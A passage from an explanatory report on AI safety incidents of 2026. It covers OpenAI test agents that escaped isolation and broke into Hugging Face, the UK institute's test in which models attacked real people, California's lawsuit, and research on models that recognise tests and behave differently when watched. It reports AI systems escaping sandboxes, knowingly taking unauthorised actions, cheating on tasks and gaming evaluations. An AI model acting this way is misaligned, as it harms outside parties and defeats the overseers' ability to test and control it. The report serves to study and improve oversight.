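| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The last two models have the same score for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it expected the attack to fail, so a more capable model with the same tendencies might go ahead. The results for GPT-6 Astra are hard to interpret because it usually stated that its results were fabricated. The newer Claude models did much better than Mythos 5, but they also suspected more often that someone was testing their alignment, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks.

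These percentages also depend heavily on the scenario. In Anthropic's simulation of its own incident, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions about 30% of the time. The same models scored 1% or less in the institute's experiment. Anthropic's exercise had no permitted solution, which may explain much of the difference. Mythos 5 did worst in both tests, but neither figure estimates how often the models would act this way in ordinary use.

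### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The intrusion into Hugging Face was much larger, and there were several warnings before it. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models, chiefly an internal research model that it never planned to release. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that these models had broken into Hugging Face, and stated that its tests ran in a "highly isolated environment". Agents had in fact been getting out of such environments since May, as the company's later technical report shows:

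| Date in 2026 | What happened | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Agents that were meant to work alone began leaving messages for one another, and by 26 May some had reached the internet without permission | An internal team noticed in late May, but the leaders who handled the July incidents did not grasp its significance |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to a cybersecurity test | The staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop |
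| 5 July | A second alert led staff to find that agents had taken control of an internal service | They took the service offline and blocked the routes they had found |
| 7 July | – | OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests |
| 8 July | Agents got back onto the internet | – |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face stopped the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July |
| 19 July | A third alert flagged unusual activity | OpenAI began stopping the tests and, the next day, connected them to Hugging Face |

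OpenAI reports that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Hugging Face found the agents had also gained access to five customer datasets. OpenAI's own customer data and products were unaffected.

The agents were looking for answers to the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces much of the trouble to tasks that may have had no solution. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident. Agents rarely gave up, and some took greater risks the longer they worked. Much of this effort was unnecessary because most agents already had the answer that the test required, but wrongly believed they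 also needed to prove they had found it in the intended way.

Some agents noted in their reasoning that attacking an outside company was probably unauthorised, but did it anyway. OpenAI also found that related behaviour, such as probing the limits of the test environment, had become more common during one of the research model's training runs. Someone searching the records of that run before the July tests could therefore have found the tendency.

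A behavioural check worked on 27 June, when the monitoring tool raised its alert, but nobody was required to act on it. A rule requiring staff to halt any test in which an agent leaves its permitted area would probably have stopped that run. OpenAI acknowledges that, with hindsight, some early signals could have prompted a quicker response. It has since announced tighter isolation, more monitoring of models' reasoning and stricter alignment requirements throughout a model's life. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, published their own investigation of the models' behaviour on the same day as OpenAI's report.

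### Which rules covered these settings

| Case | What was in writing | What the system did | Whether a safety framework or AI law covered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | The Model Spec discouraged sycophancy | Flattered users and urged impulsive actions | No. OpenAI's framework concerned severe harms such as biological weapons, and the main EU and California rules came later |
| Grok | xAI's policy forbade pornographic likenesses | Made sexualised images of real people | Partly. The Digital Services Act applied to X, while xAI's framework concentrated on catastrophic misuse and loss of control |
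| Anthropic's tests | The instructions stated that there was no internet access | Broke into real systems | Weakly. Anthropic set requirements for partners running such tests only afterwards |
| The UK institute's test | The challenge took place on a simulated network | Tried to deceive and attack real people | Barely. The frameworks bind developers, and a government institute ran the test |
| OpenAI's tests | OpenAI described the environment as highly isolated | Broke into Hugging Face | Apparently not at the time |

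OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during development only at the Critical level, which the company first applied two months after the intrusion. At the High level, the main condition concerns release, and OpenAI was never going to release the research model. The company said in July that it would review the incident under the framework, but that doesn't mean the framework had required better containment beforehand.

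The law offered little more. Nobody has reported any injuries from Anthropic's incidents, so they probably fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, as the Hugging Face intrusion did. The European Commission could not enforce its rules on general-purpose AI until five days after the UK institute shut down its test. The model's clearest breach in the UK case was of the terms of service of GitHub, a private code-hosting company, which confirmed the violation.

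There is a reasonable case for leaving safeguards off during such tests, because testing a model that refuses every hacking task would reveal nothing about how dangerous it could be if someone removed its safeguards. But this does not justify a poorly isolated test environment. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended, and AISI (2026) likewise insists that a test environment must prevent harm however the model behaves.

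### California's lawsuit

No AI-specific rule clearly applied, so California used older, more general laws. On 16 November its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under the state's public nuisance law and its Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and with constant oversight. According to the complaint, the company actually ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, and failed to follow its own internal policies. The complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". The court has not yet tested these allegations.

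OpenAI's published timeline gives some support to the claim that it missed signs, because staff saw the May activity and the June alert. The timeline does not establish that the public assurances were misleading. That depends on exactly what OpenAI said and when, and how closely it was monitoring its tests at the time. It would be harder still to show that OpenAI knew its safeguards were inadequate. The company says the people responsible had not understood what the early signs meant.

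The two sides also disagree about how OpenAI found out. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims it learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face informed it of the attack. OpenAI says its own monitoring flagged suspicious activity on 19 July, and that it then contacted Hugging Face and worked out the connection. On either account, Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the intrusion three days before OpenAI detected anything.

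The number of incidents is also disputed. Xinhua reports that the complaint alleges OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, while it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. Some of the undisclosed incidents may have been minor, and the two counts may use different definitions. A dated list of all the incidents, with what each agent did and how staff found out, would settle most of the dispute.

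OpenAI said it is working to address misaligned activity by its models, and that the lawsuit targets a problem faced by "every major AI lab", according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). The incidents at Anthropic and the UK institute support the second point. But even if its competitors share the problem, OpenAI could still have misled the public about how well it was handling it.

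The state wants the court to order changes in how OpenAI operates, repayment of any money it gained improperly, and a penalty of up to $2,500 per violation for each of the two defendants. If the court counted 80 losses of control as one violation each, the penalty would be at most $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. It could be far larger if the court counted a violation for every customer who received a misleading assurance. A binding order on how OpenAI contains and monitors its tests would probably matter more than either penalty.

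The attorney general also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation that preceded the lawsuit. According to the complaint, the company answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If that is accurate, it may take a court order to obtain the internal policies and monitoring records needed to judge the main allegation.

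## Models that can tell they are being tested

A good result on a behavioural check is useful only if the system acts the same way outside the test. Otherwise the result is another document certifying something the system doesn't do. Volkswagen's diesel cars, for example, passed laboratory certification in the United States but polluted far more on the road.

### Volkswagen's certified cars

The environmental group ICCT wanted the road tests that exposed the cars to show European lawmakers that diesel cars could run cleanly, according to CAFEE (2019), the engine research centre at West Virginia University that ran the tests. Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016) put the award for the project at only about $69,387.

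In the spring of 2013 the centre fitted three diesel cars with portable measuring equipment and drove them along set routes in California. The engineers drove one car nearly 4,000 kilometres, mostly on highways between California and Washington State, and also tested two of the cars in a state laboratory, according to ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S*. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) reports that, on the road, one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides and the other 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW X5, averaged at or below the limit, according to CarAdvice's *How a university team revealed Volkswagen’s emissions testing defeat device in 2014*. The BMW's result made it much less likely that faulty equipment or unusually demanding routes explained the Volkswagen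 results.

The centre submitted its report in May 2014. In September 2015 Volkswagen's engineers admitted to using a "defeat device", software that recognised a laboratory test and cut emissions during the test. People programmed this deception deliberately, but a language model could learn to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it.

However, a gap between results in testing and in real use does not prove deception. ICCT found that diesel vehicles in general emit more nitrogen oxides on the road than in certification tests, for reasons that can include poor maintenance and badly designed tests. Amsterdam's welfare model also did worse in use than in testing, although it could not detect that it was being tested.

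### Recognising a test, saying so and acting on it

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell, or its tendency to say, that it is being tested. Recognising a test, mentioning it and behaving differently because of it are separate. A model might recognise a test without mentioning it, or write "this looks like a test" and then do what it would have done anyway.

A model's ability to detect tests makes their results misleading only if it changes the model's behaviour, but the effect can be large even if the model often misclassifies situations. Suppose a model misbehaves 10% of the time when it classifies a situation as real and never when it classifies it as a test. If it classifies 80% of tests and 80% of real situations correctly, it will misbehave in 2% of tests and 8% of real situations, so the test understates the problem by a factor of four.

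### How well models recognise tests

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use by showing them 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. After each transcript, they asked the model up to five questions, such as whether the conversation came from a benchmark or a live product. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. This score is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google beat that company's older ones.

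Li and colleagues treat these scores as an upper limit on how often a model would notice a test without being asked, assuming it answers honestly. The scores also depend heavily on how the question is worded. On transcripts from two tests of programming and office work, GPT-5.4 almost never chose "test" when asked about the motivation behind the task, but usually did when asked where the transcript came from.

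Some features of the transcripts may have helped the models tell real ones from tests. About 44% of the real transcripts showed a model working as an agent, compared with 24% of the test ones, so a model could have done somewhat better by judging the type of task. Writing style also affected the scores. Every model rated the real transcripts written by Claude Opus 4.5 as less test-like than those written by other models, and the writer's identity explained about 11% of the variation in scores for real transcripts.

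### Silence is weak evidence

A model may recognise a test without mentioning it. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) looked for internal signs of recognition in six open models. They compared each model's internal activity on 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they suggested real use or a test, and used the difference to build a simple detector, called a probe. They then tried the probe on real chat requests and on questions from an honesty test. At the best point in each network, it scored above 0.7 on the same scale as before.

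Yet the models rarely mentioned testing. Each one answered 1,000 honesty-test prompts three times, and at least 93.9% of its answers contained no sign of awareness. The probe's readings barely predicted which answers would mention a test, and in most of the models they did no better than readings taken in a random direction.

This may mean that the models recognise tests without saying so, or the probe may partly detect other differences between real chats and test questions, such as topic, style and length. Either way, a developer can't conclude that a model mistook a test for real use just because it didn't mention being tested.

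Training appears to affect a model's ability to recognize tests differently from its tendency to mention them. Heidari and colleagues found the internal distinction in the open Olmo models before they were trained as assistants. It became clearer when the models learned from example answers, then changed little in later training. But the larger model mentioned testing more often after the final stage, which rewards correct answers. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, also found a large increase at that stage. They suggest that models learning to earn rewards may also learn to anticipate what an evaluator wants.

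Training can also teach a model not to mention its suspicion that it is being tested. According to *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, Anthropic accidentally trained Claude Mythos and Opus 4.7 partly on how their written reasoning looked. This may have taught them to omit suspicions they still had, in which case counting their remarks about testing would underestimate their awareness.

### Telling a model that it is in a test

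The easiest way to measure the effect of awareness is to run the same task with and without telling the model it is being tested. *Value Leakage* (2026), a study of whether models' own values bias their answers, added a sentence to each prompt saying that the prompt was part of an evaluation of the model's behaviour. Almost all the models tested this way mentioned testing more often and showed less bias, in many cases much less.

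The effect can differ sharply between two versions of the same model. In peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, Claude models worked on a task that offered a tempting way to cheat:

| Model | Cheating rate without a note | Cheating rate with a note about testing |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The author calls these results tentative, and they come from a single environment. By the usual formula for comparing two rates, about 30 runs of each version would be enough to detect a fall from 34% to 7%, but about 2,400 runs of each would be needed to confirm a fall from 57% to 53%. The experiment therefore gives good reason to think that the note changed Fable 5.2's behaviour on this task, but provides little evidence about whether it had a small effect on Fable 5.1.

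A note about testing may also work as an instruction to behave carefully. A person told "we are measuring your behaviour" might take more care just because their behaviour was mentioned. To separate the two effects, a tester could add a third version that asks the model to behave carefully without mentioning a test. If cheating fell as much in that version as in the one with the note, awareness of the test would not be needed to explain the change.

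Awareness of being tested sometimes changes only the style of an answer. *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025) tested one open model, GPT-OSS-20B, on maths problems with either exam-like or everyday wording. The exam wording produced longer reasoning but no consistent gain in accuracy.

### Do remarks about testing drive behaviour?

Some researchers doubt that a model's remarks about testing much affect what it does, and others doubt that awareness of being tested matters much at all. Heidari and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff whose title states that awareness has "limited effect on behaviour".

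The best evidence about models' remarks that they are being tested comes from suppressing those remarks. Feng and colleagues looked for neurons, the small units of a network, whose activity changed most when a model wrote about being tested. They then held thousands of these neurons at their ordinary level while the model responded to harmful requests. Without this change, between 12.6% and 51.8% of responses mentioned testing, depending on the model and the test. With 5,000 neurons fixed, at most 1.4% did.

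In QwQ-32B, the open model they studied most closely, refusals of harmful requests fell too. The drop also appeared, from 56.5% to 46.4%, on questions where the model mentioned testing neither before nor after the change, so it is weaker evidence than it seems that the model had refused partly because it had noticed a test. Fixing the same number of randomly chosen neurons left refusals at 54.5%.

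Feng and colleagues then divided the total fall in refusals between three possible causes:

| Possible cause | Share of the fall |
|---|---|
| The model no longer wrote that it was in a test | 4–10% |
| The neurons no longer pushed the model directly towards refusing | 48–57% |
| Other internal changes, including any loss of unspoken awareness | 39–47% |

The sceptics therefore seem to be right about the remarks themselves, at least for this model, because their estimated contribution is so small that it could be zero. Unspoken awareness could have contributed much more in this experiment, though at most 39–47%.

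The result also casts doubt on some of the evidence that models behave more safely when they recognise a test. Earlier experiments suppressed this awareness and found that models became less safe, but if the same neurons support awareness and refusal, those experiments may have weakened refusal directly. Studies have also found that models refuse more often when they mention a test, but an obviously artificial request for help with a crime might be both easier to recognise as a test and easier to refuse.

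The UK institute's replay of the Mythos 5 incident also supports the sceptics, because evidence that the target was real changed the model's answers but not its attacks. The experiments with notes support the opposite view, but they do not contradict the neuron study, because a note can change what a model believes as well as what it writes. Together, these studies suggest that counting remarks is a poor way to estimate the effect of awareness, and that the effect has to be measured separately for each model.

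### The latest system cards

For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, Anthropic used a measure closer to behaviour. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity examined each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that internal signs of awareness were connected to a real choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts reached that level, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

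cheema objects that the system card offers little or no estimate of whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. This is a serious omission. A model that suspects a test and adds a polite warning could count towards the 43%, and so could one that suspects a test and decides not to steal a password.

Test awareness can make a model's measured rate of misbehavior too low. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of all transcripts, and every case falls among the 57% where awareness did not shape a choice. If the model would have misbehaved equally often in the other 43% without that awareness, the true rate would be about 1.8%. It could be much higher if awareness is concentrated in the most tempting scenarios. That is plausible, because *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of findings on the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, reports that clear remarks about testing appeared mainly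 in the most extreme scenarios.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September, shows why a very good test result can be hard to interpret. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards did so in 48% of cases, and Astra did so in none. But Astra mentioned testing much more often than Sol. The outside evaluator Apollo Research concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its own tests "do not provide substantial evidence" about whether Astra was aligned, according to the AI publication Transformer.

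Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI expanded its discussion of these limits, adding that the absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings. Astra's attacks on outsiders in the UK institute's simulation support that caution. But Astra usually described its results there as fabricated, so it may have attacked because it thought nothing was at stake. Awareness of being tested can therefore make a model look worse as well as better.

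Apollo had reached a similar conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6 in January. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes the system card as reporting that Apollo found no egregious misalignment in preliminary tests, but did not believe it could learn much without substantial further experiments. Admitting this is more useful than reporting a clean result without qualification. In the system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic also took account of evidence from outside its planned tests, raising its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because of the summer's cybersecurity incidents.

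Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even if the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated. Otherwise, a developer could count every good result in a model's favour and explain away every bad one as a reaction to an unrealistic test.

### Building tests from real use

One remedy is to make tests out of real conversations. A developer removes the last reply from an old conversation, has the new model write its own, and checks the result for problems. The request is real, so it lacks the odd details that often reveal that a scenario is invented.

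OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in safety tests, Astra responded more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to challenging requests drawn from actual use and from people trying to provoke bad answers. This is useful evidence of improvement, but it does not show how closely the test results match Astra's behaviour after release.

Rewriting only the last reply leaves some clues that the conversation is a test, because the earlier replies still carry the style of the model that wrote them. Li and colleagues had models rewrite up to nine of the final messages in a conversation. The original model's identity still explained 8% to 11% of the variation in how test-like the conversation seemed, and this share did not fall steadily as they replaced more messages. They recommend using conversations from the same family of models where possible.

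Old conversations also can't include requests that people will make only once a model becomes more capable. And if an agent tries to take an action during the replay, such as sending an email or deleting a file, the tester has to simulate the results, and the model may notice that they aren't real.

### More realistic settings

A tester who has to invent a scenario can still remove the clues that matter most. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) separates clues in the task from clues in the setting by comparing tests with records of real work on similar tasks. A model asked to examine code used in AI safety research might suspect a test because of the subject, but it would have the same suspicion if an employee made the request in real work, so the test would still be representative. A fake company name or an implausibly empty computer is a bigger problem because it appears only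 in the test.

Some evidence indicates that ordinary tasks reveal faults that obvious traps miss. peralice found that Fable 5.2 almost never cheated in most of the environments built to tempt it, but did cheat on a standard programming task with exploitable flaws. This was only one task, but it suggests that testers should include some work that nobody designed as a trap.

The most convincing setting for a hacking test is the real internet, but the intrusions of summer 2026 showed the risk of giving a model access to it. Testers can copy real websites and services into an isolated network instead, though keeping thousands of details believable takes a lot of work, and a more capable model may notice smaller mistakes.

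### Reading internal signs

If a test can't be made fully convincing, a developer can try to measure whether the model recognised it as a test. Probes don't rely on what the model writes. The probe that Feng and colleagues used scored 0.81 at telling test prompts from real-use ones, on prompts it had not seen before. That is reliable enough to reveal a difference between large groups of transcripts, but not to settle whether a model recognised a particular test.

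A developer can also suppress the internal signs of test awareness and run the test again. If misbehaviour rises, the original result may have been too favourable. The neuron study shows how easily this comparison can mislead, because suppressing those signs may also damage the model's safety training. When Feng and colleagues preserved the part of the neurons' output that supports refusal, they recovered about half of the lost refusals while mentions of testing stayed rare. They also found that fixing only 1,000 neurons greatly reduced mentions of testing on one set of harmful tasks but hardly changed refusals.

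These methods require access to the model's internals. Outside researchers have that access for open models but need the developer's permission for the strongest closed ones. An embedded assessor could run the same test with the model's awareness of being tested left unchanged, suppressed and increased, and publish all three misbehaviour rates. That would answer much of cheema's objection.

### Watching models after release

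Monitoring after release covers real use, so it can find problems that every earlier test missed, as it did with GPT-4o's flattery. Monitoring also makes it harder for a model to behave differently when it is being checked, because monitored and unmonitored conversations look the same to the model.

The main objection is privacy, since people tell chatbots about their health, their work and their relationships. A developer could reduce the intrusion as follows:

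1. A program labels each conversation by what the model did, such as praising a plan when the user had asked for criticism.
2. The program discards names and other identifying details.
3. Staff see only the number of conversations with each label, and only if the label covers at least 1,000 people.
4. They compare those numbers with the rates that the model's tests predicted.

This would work well for common faults and badly for rare ones. If a fault affected 50 people in every million, the developer would need data from 20 million people before staff could see it. Lowering the minimum to 100 people would let them see it with data from two million, but people in smaller groups are easier to identify. The labelling program would also make mistakes, so someone would have to check a sample of conversations by hand, preferably from users who had agreed to it.

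Monitoring also detects a harm only after it has begun. That may be tolerable for flattery, which a developer can quickly reverse, but not for helping someone build a weapon. For such dangers, developers still have to rely on tests before release, where a model has the most clues that it is being tested.
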